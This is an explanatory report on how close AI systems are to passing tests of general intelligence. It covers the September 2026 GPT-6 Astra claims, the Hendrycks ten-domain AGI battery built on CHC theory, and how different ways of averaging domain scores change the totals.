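# How close AI systems are to passing full tests of general intelligence, and what benchmark trends can say about when they will

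## What a test of general intelligence is, and why the question became urgent in 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability in all areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory, vision and planning. Benjamin Todd's early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* traces the term to around 2007, when the researcher Ben Goertzel introduced it as a contrast to "narrow" AI, which handles only a small range of tasks, such as playing chess. Several of the largest AI companies now give AGI as their goal. Researchers have no accepted test for whether a system has reached AGI, but they have many tests of particular abilities. In recent years, several groups have tried to combine such tests to cover the whole of human cognition.

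### Benchmarks and how to read them

Most public knowledge about what AI models can do comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, consists of difficult questions from many academic disciplines, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model central to the events below, scored 57.2% on it using tools, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

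A figure like that means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, tested about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. People who gave up on a level do not count towards its median, so the baseline is a little harder to match than the average person's performance.

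Scores also depend on the harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions during a test. Astra's best result on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% in a standard harness, where the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. The same model's best result was 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect recall rather than the skill the test was meant to measure. OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but its training data might have included the older flaws, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026.

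A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. A system much better at mathematics could score at most 2.4 points higher, so the benchmark can measure little further progress.

A test battery is a set of tests chosen to cover many distinct abilities, with the results reported together. The IQ tests that psychologists give are batteries. They have separate sections for defining words, doing arithmetic, repeating strings of digits and completing visual patterns.

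### Why one hard benchmark cannot establish generality

When a person passes a very hard exam, an employer can infer a good deal about abilities the exam did not test. Someone who wins a medal at the mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also keep track of a project for a fortnight and learn a new video game. The inference works because abilities tend to go together in people. Nobody has shown that they go together in the same way in machines, and plenty of evidence suggests that they do not. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

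Modern language models can do many more kinds of task than calculators, but they have the same gap between what they do well and what they do badly. Todd described the leading systems of early 2026, the generation of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks lasting several hours, but worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, and worse than children at Pokémon. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, treats generality (how many kinds of task a system can do) and performance (how well it does each) as separate scales. Making a benchmark harder extends its range only on the performance scale, so a harder mathematics test would not have revealed the weaknesses Todd described.

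A single well-chosen test might be enough if having some abilities means having the others too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds a similar view about language. As Musser reports the argument, predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and a system that has mastered it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI came with the first large language models, and said so with Peter Norvig in a 2023 essay. The argument is reasonable support for breadth but doesn't establish human-level ability, because a system may attempt every task and still do some of them badly, which is the pattern Todd describes.

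People who make benchmarks mostly agree that their own cannot serve as full tests of general intelligence. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. It repeated the point after Astra's result, saying that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the outside world. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and little else. He thinks the "G" in AGI probably means that there will never be a single test for it.

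Researchers have therefore turned to batteries of tests. Fortune (2026) described several recent attempts to make the measurement more rigorous. Google DeepMind had just published a framework, and in 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had published a battery covering ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-5 scored 57%. A battery can reveal weaknesses that a single test would miss. It can still miss abilities for which nobody has written a good test, which is why Todd guesses that even a score of 100% would fall short of AGI.

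### Tests proposed since Turing

The search for a decisive test is older than the term AGI. In 1950 Alan Turing set aside the question of what intelligence is and proposed an imitation game. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Since the judge may ask about anything, the game arguably tests generality. Language models have now passed versions of it. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, summarised by the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2026), judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Few researchers concluded that GPT-4.5 was AGI. A five-minute chat leaves out most of what people can do, and passing for a person depends partly on conversational style.

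Other proposals set tasks that seemed to need many abilities at once. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The coffee test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Goertzel's robot student has to enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a system has to solve problems it has never seen, using the objects in the room.

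To pass the Lovelace Test, proposed by Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci, a machine must originate something its designers cannot explain from its design. The designers of a neural network can rarely trace a particular output to its causes, so it is hard to say what would now count as failing.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which places a system in a series of computer-generated interactive environments and measures how well it adapts across them, whatever its speed. The test assesses generality through the range of environments rather than a single task. Today's test batteries take a similar approach, but base their range of tasks on the study of human abilities.

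### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations, and presented it as a model that can operate ordinary software much as a person does. At a briefing for reporters, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a plainer version, "I think we're there", and his remark that readers could decide for themselves.

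Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote, without hedging, "AGI has arrived." TechSpot (2026) noted that it was Huang's second such declaration that year. Nvidia had a financial interest in the claim. It had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it does not make the claim false.

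Neither executive offered a test. The Next Web interpreted Brockman as relying on an OpenAI definition of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans". But he was less precise in a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch, where he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that people have their own definitions. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently gone further, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

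The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, objecting that the post contained "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the exchange and accuses the sceptics of changing their standard, since some of the tasks Marcus now asks for look more like superintelligence than ordinary human ability. This complaint has some merit. A standard that few individual people could meet is a poor test of human-level ability, and critics who keep raising the standard give the companies an excuse to ignore it.

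A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra's published results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the decades. It had direct results for recent benchmarks. Besides the scores already given, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society lists evidence only from earlier GPT models, so we can reasonably guess, but not confirm, that Astra could hold a conversation at least as well as GPT-4.5.

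Other proposed dimensions of general intelligence were not directly evaluated on Astra. The published results covered reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. None of these involves finding a kettle in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the results don't show whether Astra could pass the coffee test. The society's comparison also included a list of ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count completing eight as strong evidence of generality.

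The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. When the society wrote, the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. If the proof holds, it is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but a claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on Astra's own abilities.

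### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the argument that September did not separate the questions of what AGI means, how current systems score against that definition, and when a system will pass. Agüera y Arcas and Huang both say AGI is here, but they date its arrival years apart because Agüera y Arcas means breadth alone. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. No benchmark result could settle that disagreement, because the two sides want different things measured.

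Todd compares four prominent definitions, and ARC Prize uses a fifth. Each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Source of the definition | What counts as AGI | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Whether employers would choose the AI for almost any job |
| Google DeepMind, *Levels of AGI* | Performance at the median of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks | Comparisons with people trained in each task |
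| Hendrycks, Bengio and colleagues | Human versatility across ten cognitive capabilities | A battery with a test for each capability |
| Geoffrey Hinton | At least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | A very broad battery |
| ARC Prize | The ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Unfamiliar tasks, with a count of the experience needed |

People have long disagreed about what AGI means, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) treats this disagreement as a reason for the field to give up AGI as a shared goal. To measure AGI, though, it is enough to choose one definition and state what it leaves out. The full range of human cognitive abilities is a workable definition because psychologists already know a good deal about how to test them in people. It leaves out physical skill and also economic value, which depends on wages and regulation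 as well as ability. With the definition fixed, evidence can show how current systems score. This report covers those scores before it considers when systems will pass, because any flaws in the scores will also affect forecasts based on them.

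## The ten-domain battery that put GPT-5 at 57%

The best-known attempt to measure AGI with a test battery is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025). It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility is the breadth of a system's abilities and proficiency is their depth. The battery covers ten domains of cognition, drawn from a psychological theory of human abilities, and each is worth 10 percentage points. A system's total is its AGI Score, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

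The definition compares a system with one educated person rather than the combined knowledge of all educated people, so an AI could qualify without outdoing specialists in their own fields. It leaves out economic value because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who rejected Jensen Huang's claim in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory behind the battery.

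### How psychologists map human abilities

That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It sorts human cognitive abilities into broad and narrow ones based on how people's test scores correlate. Its main tool is factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many tests by a small number of unobserved quantities called factors.

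Suppose a thousand people take two verbal tests (vocabulary and general information) and two puzzle tests (picture puzzles and number series). Scores on the two verbal tests correlate at 0.7 and scores on the two puzzle tests at 0.6, but each verbal test correlates with each puzzle test at only 0.35. Factor analysis treats a score as the person's level on a factor multiplied by a loading, plus a remainder specific to the test. The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. If two tests share only one factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings on it.

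A single factor cannot produce these numbers, because loadings high enough to explain the correlations within each pair would put the correlations between the pairs at about 0.65 instead of 0.35. Two factors can fit them. If the loadings within each pair are equal, each verbal test loads at about 0.84 on a verbal factor (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.7), and each puzzle test loads at about 0.77 on a reasoning factor (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6). The two factors must then correlate at about 0.54, because 0.84 × 0.77 × 0.54 ≈ 0.35.

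Since the factors correlate, researchers can repeat the analysis on the factors themselves, and they find a general factor, known as *g*. CHC theory therefore has three levels: *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, count 16 broad abilities in McGrew's version of the theory.

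Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human cognition. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have moved towards its design since the late 1990s. Hendrycks and colleagues also refer readers to two 2019 papers on the theory's limitations, one titled *Deconstructing CHC*. AI researchers had mostly argued about general intelligence without using this literature, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), although psychologists already had a working definition of the term.

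### Using the map for machines

The battery covers most of McGrew's 16 broad abilities, but it merges two mental speed abilities into one domain and splits long-term memory into two, one for storing new information and one for retrieving it. Jolakoski and colleagues count six abilities as left out. According to its appendices, the battery covers two of these slightly, since the general knowledge domain includes specialised knowledge and the speed domain includes a test of moving a mouse pointer. The other four, which are smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement and physical coordination, have no tests.

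A harder problem is that factor analysis describes differences among people. CHC theory treats vocabulary and puzzle-solving as separate abilities because some people are much better at one than at the other. AI models might differ along other lines, and the pattern of their differences has already changed once. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to models' scores on four benchmarks. Among models from 2023 and 2024, one component accounted for 92% of the variation, so a model that did better on one benchmark nearly always did better on the others. That share fell to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The second component grew from a fifteenth of the size of the first to more than half. Four benchmarks are a small sample of cognition, but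 the structure of AI abilities is not yet settled if it can shift this much in a couple of years.

The same paper describes a study in which researchers ranked language models by their scores on human psychometric tests, and then by their behaviour on corresponding tasks. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism, models that scored higher on the tests tended to show less of the trait in their behaviour. This matters less for tests of ability than for tests of attitude, because a model can profess an attitude that it doesn't act on, but claiming an ability doesn't help it solve a puzzle.

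In practice, Hendrycks and colleagues use CHC theory as a checklist, with 10 points for each domain. In people, tests of fluid reasoning strongly predict scores on other cognitive tests, but the researchers note that this may not be true of AI systems, so they give reasoning no extra weight.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a clear advantage of borrowing a checklist from psychology. Psychologists settled the structure before anyone had scored a model on it, so a developer cannot quietly drop the domains in which its own system does badly. But building the battery also required new choices, including how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight them, and a century of research on human test scores does not validate those choices.

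### The ten domains and their points

The table gives the division of points within each domain and the scores of both models.

| Domain | How the 10 points divide | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
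| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding false recall 4 | 4 | 4 |
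| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten simple tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%, but Hendrycks and colleagues give 57% on their website. The difference comes from working memory, where the summary table gave the model 5 points although the detailed scores (2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combinations) add up to 4.

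The tasks are often much simpler than those in well-known AI benchmarks. In one, the system has to count the r's in "raspberry", and in another it has to say "hello" as soon as it has read the instruction. The tasks are meant to isolate particular abilities, because a system can often pass a complicated test by using a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. For example, a model that makes up facts can look them up with a search tool, so the tests for made-up facts don't allow searching.

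### On-the-spot reasoning, worked through

The on-the-spot reasoning domain tests what psychologists call fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems when habit and learned routines aren't enough. GPT-4 scored 0 in this domain and GPT-5 scored 7, the largest gain in any of the ten domains.

Deduction is worth 2 points. In one sample question, Mark spent last night either at the gym or visiting his teacher. He would have visited his teacher only with an appointment, and he had none. If he drove, he did not go to the gym. The correct conclusion is that he did not drive, because he must have been at the gym. GPT-5 earned both points, which are awarded for reaching the human level of 86% correct on LogiQA 2.0, a dataset of such problems.

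Induction, the discovery of a rule from examples, is worth 4 points. The authors test it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are grids of figures with one figure missing. The test-taker has to work out the pattern and choose the figure that completes it. Grading takes several steps:

1. The authors keep two sets of matrices private, so that developers cannot train on them. They have prepared each set in two forms, one as pictures and one as descriptions in words.
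2. The system takes both sets in one of the two forms. For each set, the grader converts the result into a percentile, which is the share of a human population that the system outperforms.
3. The grader averages the two percentiles. An average below 50 earns nothing, one from 50 up to 90 earns 1 point, and 90 or above earns 2 points.
4. The grader repeats the process for the other form and adds the points together.

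GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points. The paper reports only the sum, so GPT-5 could have done very well on one form and badly on the other, or moderately well on both. The scoring steps also hide large changes in performance. A model that rose from the 51st percentile to the 89th on both forms would gain no points, but reaching the 90th on both would then add 2.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, is worth 2 points. In one sample question, the crisps inside a can have gone mouldy, and the system has to judge whether a shopper carrying the can to the till is likely to know. Systems have to reach human-level accuracy on two datasets, 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench. GPT-5 got both points. It also got the one point for planning, which requires at least 90% on two other datasets. One sample task is to plan a two-week trip through three cities, given which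 cities have direct flights between them and when a friend will be in one of them.

Adaptation is worth 1 point. The authors measure it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. A system must make fewer than 15 errors in total to earn the point, and GPT-5 did not earn it. Its score for the domain was 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7.

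### A specification for human graders

*A Definition of AGI* provides a list of tasks with examples, whereas most AI benchmarks are datasets that a computer can score automatically. Graders must decide for themselves whether a system can do the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to use the best tests available at the time and accept that different graders will arrive at different totals.

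The authors name many existing datasets, but usually treat a good result on one as necessary but not sufficient to earn the points. For deduction and some other tasks, a good result is sufficient if the system also passes checks for memorisation. They suggest rewording questions, or using similar new ones, to check whether a model has the ability or has only memorised the test questions.

A task description can still be used with new questions after the old ones leak into training data, which would make a fixed dataset useless. But some tasks depend heavily on the grader's judgment. To pass at transcribing clear speech, a system must get fewer than 5.83% of the words wrong, which any two graders should be able to agree on. For natural conversation, the example is to have a conversation about a topic of interest, and the grader decides whether the delays and interruptions were excessive.

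Careless grading could also credit a system with an ability that it lacks. One task asks questions about a film that the system has just watched, such as who took credit for levitating Nessarose in *Wicked*. A model that had read a plot summary could answer correctly without processing any of the film. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The Raven's matrices are less vulnerable because they are private, but much of the battery depends on graders finding fresh material.

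### Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics

GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points in the three domains that rely mainly on text.

To test general knowledge, the battery relies heavily on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take to earn university credit. The pass mark is 5, the top grade, which often corresponds to the 80th percentile or better among those who sit the exam. In science, a system gets 1 point if it scores a 5 in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and 2 points if it does so in at least two, so it could receive full marks without knowing any biology. Similar rules apply to social science, which has five subjects, and history, which has four. The authors say they want to test for appreciable knowledge of each area rather than command of every subject in it.

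GPT-4 had already earned full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, but none for culture, which covers current affairs and popular culture. GPT-5 earned 1 of the 2 points for culture. It probably missed the other point in popular culture, because graders are allowed to let the system search the web for current affairs. The popular culture tasks include recognising people in pictures and continuing a well-known song from a recording.

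The reading tests range from single sentences to long documents. In a typical sentence-level question, a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because "it" was too large, and the system must identify what was too large. For writing, a system receives all 3 points if its essays score at least 4 out of 6 by the standards of the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study. The English usage tests include finding typing errors in a document of several pages.

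GPT-4 lost 4 points in this domain, while GPT-5 lost none. GPT-4 had trouble with the letters inside words, partly because language models process text in chunks called tokens rather than letter by letter. It could also take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it was imprecise about what it had taken in, so it did poorly at reading long documents and proofreading.

Each of the five areas of mathematics has 1 point for basic ability and 1 for proficiency. In arithmetic, basic ability means calculating with numbers of up to five digits, and proficiency means solving word problems. In algebra and geometry, basic ability is tested at the level of the SAT, the American university entrance test, and proficiency at the level of school mathematics competitions. Probability and calculus questions go up to undergraduate level. GPT-4 earned four of the ten points, two for arithmetic and one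 each for algebra and probability, while GPT-5 earned all ten.

### Where the 30 points came from

GPT-5 scored 7 points higher than GPT-4 in reasoning, 6 in mathematics, 6 in auditory processing, 4 in reading and writing, 4 in visual processing, 2 in working memory and 1 in general knowledge. The working memory points came from tasks with images or with combinations of text, images and sound. So 12 of the 30 points came from handling images and sound, for which GPT-4 had scored zero. A person without these abilities would be at a serious disadvantage, but adding new kinds of input and output to a model is a different kind of progress from improving its reasoning, and the total score does not distinguish between them.

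Three domains did not improve. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage, 4 for retrieval and 3 for speed. The speed points came from reading, writing and simple arithmetic. Most of the other speed tasks, such as reacting to a flash in a video or picking out the angriest of several voices, involve images, sound or a mouse pointer, which GPT-5 handled slowly. Time a model spends "thinking" also counts towards its time limit.

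GPT-5 lost 43 points, only one of them in the text-based domains and three in reasoning. The domains that supplied most of the gain between 2023 and 2025 could therefore add few more points, so extending a straight line through the 2023 and 2025 totals would be a mistake.

### How the 2025 scores compare with the models of 2026

Models have improved a great deal in mathematics since GPT-5, but the battery can't measure this because GPT-5 already has all 10 of the available points. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems are far beyond the battery's undergraduate calculus. OpenAI says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

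Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam likewise reflects specialist knowledge that the battery doesn't test. The model used tools on that exam, so the score doesn't measure its knowledge alone.

Benchmark providers have also moved on to harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains how the company compares AI models, now lists several once-standard tests as "legacy" evaluations. They include MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects; GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; and MATH-500, a selection from the MATH dataset. *A Definition of AGI* uses the full MATH dataset for its algebra and geometry thresholds. The original Humanity's Last Exam is also on the legacy list, and a version called HLE-Diamond has replaced it in the company's main index.

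The writing score is harder to update because Artificial Analysis groups its current evaluations under knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, with no heading for writing. The battery's bar is an essay that scores 4 out of 6 on the GRE, which is only competent, so a large improvement in models' prose since 2025 would not change the AGI Score either.

The 57% score measures GPT-5 in October 2025 and should not be used as a score for the systems of December 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. Jolakoski and colleagues, in a paper dated September 2026, still used the 2025 scores to represent the most capable AI.

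A newer model that kept all of GPT-5's points and gained every remaining point in knowledge and reasoning would score 61%. Any further gain would have to come from memory, vision, hearing or speed.

### What a score of 100% would mean

Hendrycks and colleagues say the "well-educated adult" in their definition needs more than a university degree, because a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area. Full marks for induction require a result at or above the 90th percentile, and a perfect total also requires competition-level geometry, undergraduate calculus and a good ear for rhythm.

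Some tasks are beyond any unaided person. The visual domain includes producing a realistic image or a short video on request. The authors acknowledge that people usually need tools to express a complicated mental picture, and they include these tasks as a stand-in for imagination. The speed tests, by contrast, require only the performance of an average well-educated adult. The pass marks are not all set at the same person's level, so 57% does not mean that GPT-5 had 57% of an ordinary educated person's ability.

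The battery has no tests of bodily skill, because its authors wanted to measure a system's mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. A system could therefore score 100% and still fail the coffee test. The authors also state that the examples are all in English, that many of the questions about culture assume an American background, and that the knowledge tests cover only a selection of subjects.

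*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies another gap in the definition, which does not make clear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model that could do every task on request but never started one itself might qualify as AGI, though people who expect an AGI to act on its own initiative would disagree.

The weights are discretionary too, as the authors say. Even with 10 points for every domain, the total depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Older versions of CHC theory treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as a single broad ability. If the battery did the same and weighted the nine resulting domains equally, GPT-5 would score about 61% instead of 57%. Jolakoski and colleagues condensed the scores into a ratio of machine to human ability and found a larger effect from dropping the two memory domains, which raised the ratio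 from 0.54 to 0.72.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall and 0% on long-term memory storage, which they compare to amnesia because the system would have to relearn the same things in every session. They recommend publishing a system's full cognitive profile, its score in each domain, alongside its AGI Score.

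## Average, weakest part or profile: how the total depends on the way scores are combined

GPT-5's 57% is the average of its ten domain scores, so full marks in mathematics partly offset a zero in long-term memory storage. Researchers who object to letting strengths offset weaknesses have proposed other ways of combining the same scores, some of which give GPT-5 a total of 0%.

### A family of averages

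Most of these rules are versions of the generalized mean. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, it is

M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

The total is calculated by raising each score to the power p, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/p. The value of p determines how easily a high score can make up for a low one.

- With p = 1, M_p is the ordinary arithmetic mean. A gain of ten points in any ability cancels a loss of ten points in any other.
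- As p approaches 0, M_p becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. Only proportions matter, so doubling one score cancels halving another. Nothing can make up for a zero, because it makes the whole product zero.
- With p = −1, M_p is the harmonic mean, which depends much more on low scores. An extra point on a score of 30 counts about 11 times as much as an extra point on a score close to 100.
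- As p falls towards minus infinity, M_p becomes the minimum. Strengths count for nothing, and only an improvement in the weakest ability raises the total.

Economists faced the same choice when they built indices of wellbeing. They use the elasticity of substitution, here 1/(1 − p), to measure how easily one thing can replace another. It is 1 for the geometric mean, grows without limit as p rises towards 1 (the arithmetic mean), and shrinks to 0 as the rule approaches the minimum. According to *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), the OECD's Better Life Index uses the arithmetic mean and the Human Development Index uses the geometric mean. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, but a low score above zero does not, which matters a great deal for GPT-5.

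### The same ten scores under different rules

GPT-5's domain scores are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%, with the 0% in memory storage. The table shows the total under each rule, and what it would be if only the memory storage score rose to 10% or 50%. The last row is a measure explained below.

| Rule | Memory storage at 0 | At 10 | At 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57 | 58 | 62 |
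| Geometric mean (p near 0) | 0 | 49 | 57 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 37 | 53 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Coherence score | 23 | 48 | 57 |

The arithmetic mean rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, while the geometric mean stayed at 0% because both models scored zero on memory storage. Giving GPT-5 a moderately good memory would add only 5 points to the arithmetic mean but would take the geometric mean most of the way to 100%.

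All these rules give 100% when, and only when, every domain is at 100%, so the same systems would count as AGI under any of them. But the rules differ in how far they place other systems from AGI, so a percentage can't be read as a share of the distance covered unless there is some reason to prefer the rule behind it.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses a weighted geometric mean for its index of AI capability, so a zero on any axis makes the total zero. *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (Chojecki, 2025) develops that index further and offers a rule outside the family. This rule takes an average and subtracts penalties for the variance between groups of tasks and for the resources used. In a simple version with a variance penalty weight of 1 and no resource penalty, GPT-5's ten scores would give 47%.

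A variance penalty can lower a system's total when one of its scores improves. With a penalty weight of 2, raising GPT-5's general knowledge from 90% to 100% would lower its total from 37.4% to 36.9%, because the profile would become more uneven. Chojecki's axioms allow this because they guarantee a higher total only for improvements that don't increase the spread.

### A score averaged over many rules

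Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, plots M_p for every p from −1 to 1 and divides the area under the curve by its width, instead of choosing a single value of p. The curve is high and nearly flat for a balanced system but drops steeply as p falls for an uneven one. Fourati stops at −1 because at lower values of p, progress outside the weakest domain hardly changes the score.

A negative power of zero is undefined, so Fourati replaces each zero score with one millionth of full marks. GPT-5 then scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. The paper also lists a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 because of this replacement; without the replacement, it would be 0%.

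The second version of the paper keeps all the figures from the first, including an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5. These figures use the uncorrected score for working memory. The corrected profile gives a coherence score of about 23%, so the error makes little difference.

The choice of floor matters more. Raising it to 1% of full marks would lift GPT-5 from 23% to about 36%. If a grader awarded GPT-5 one of the battery's 100 points for memory storage, the coherence score would roughly double, to 48%. Graders have to use their own judgment, so it is a weakness that the total depends so heavily on whether one score is exactly zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends disclosing discretionary choices such as weights, and the floor and the range of p should be disclosed too.

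Fourati argues that the stricter score is more accurate, noting that it is close to results on hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18%, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its coherence score of 7%. But these percentages measure different things, and a benchmark's designers can lower its scores as much as they like by choosing harder questions.

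The resemblance also disappears in a second test, which Fourati added in the later version. It uses 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, covering areas such as science, mathematics, coding, images and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro's coherence score on these benchmarks is 67% and its arithmetic mean is 72%, but it scored only 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

None of the 17 benchmarks behind Gemini 3 Pro's 67% tests memory storage, the ability that pulled GPT-5's total down. The 67% therefore does not mean that Gemini 3 Pro was nearly three times as close to AGI as GPT-5. Fourati similarly warns that such a percentage measures progress towards AGI only if the tests cover every essential ability.

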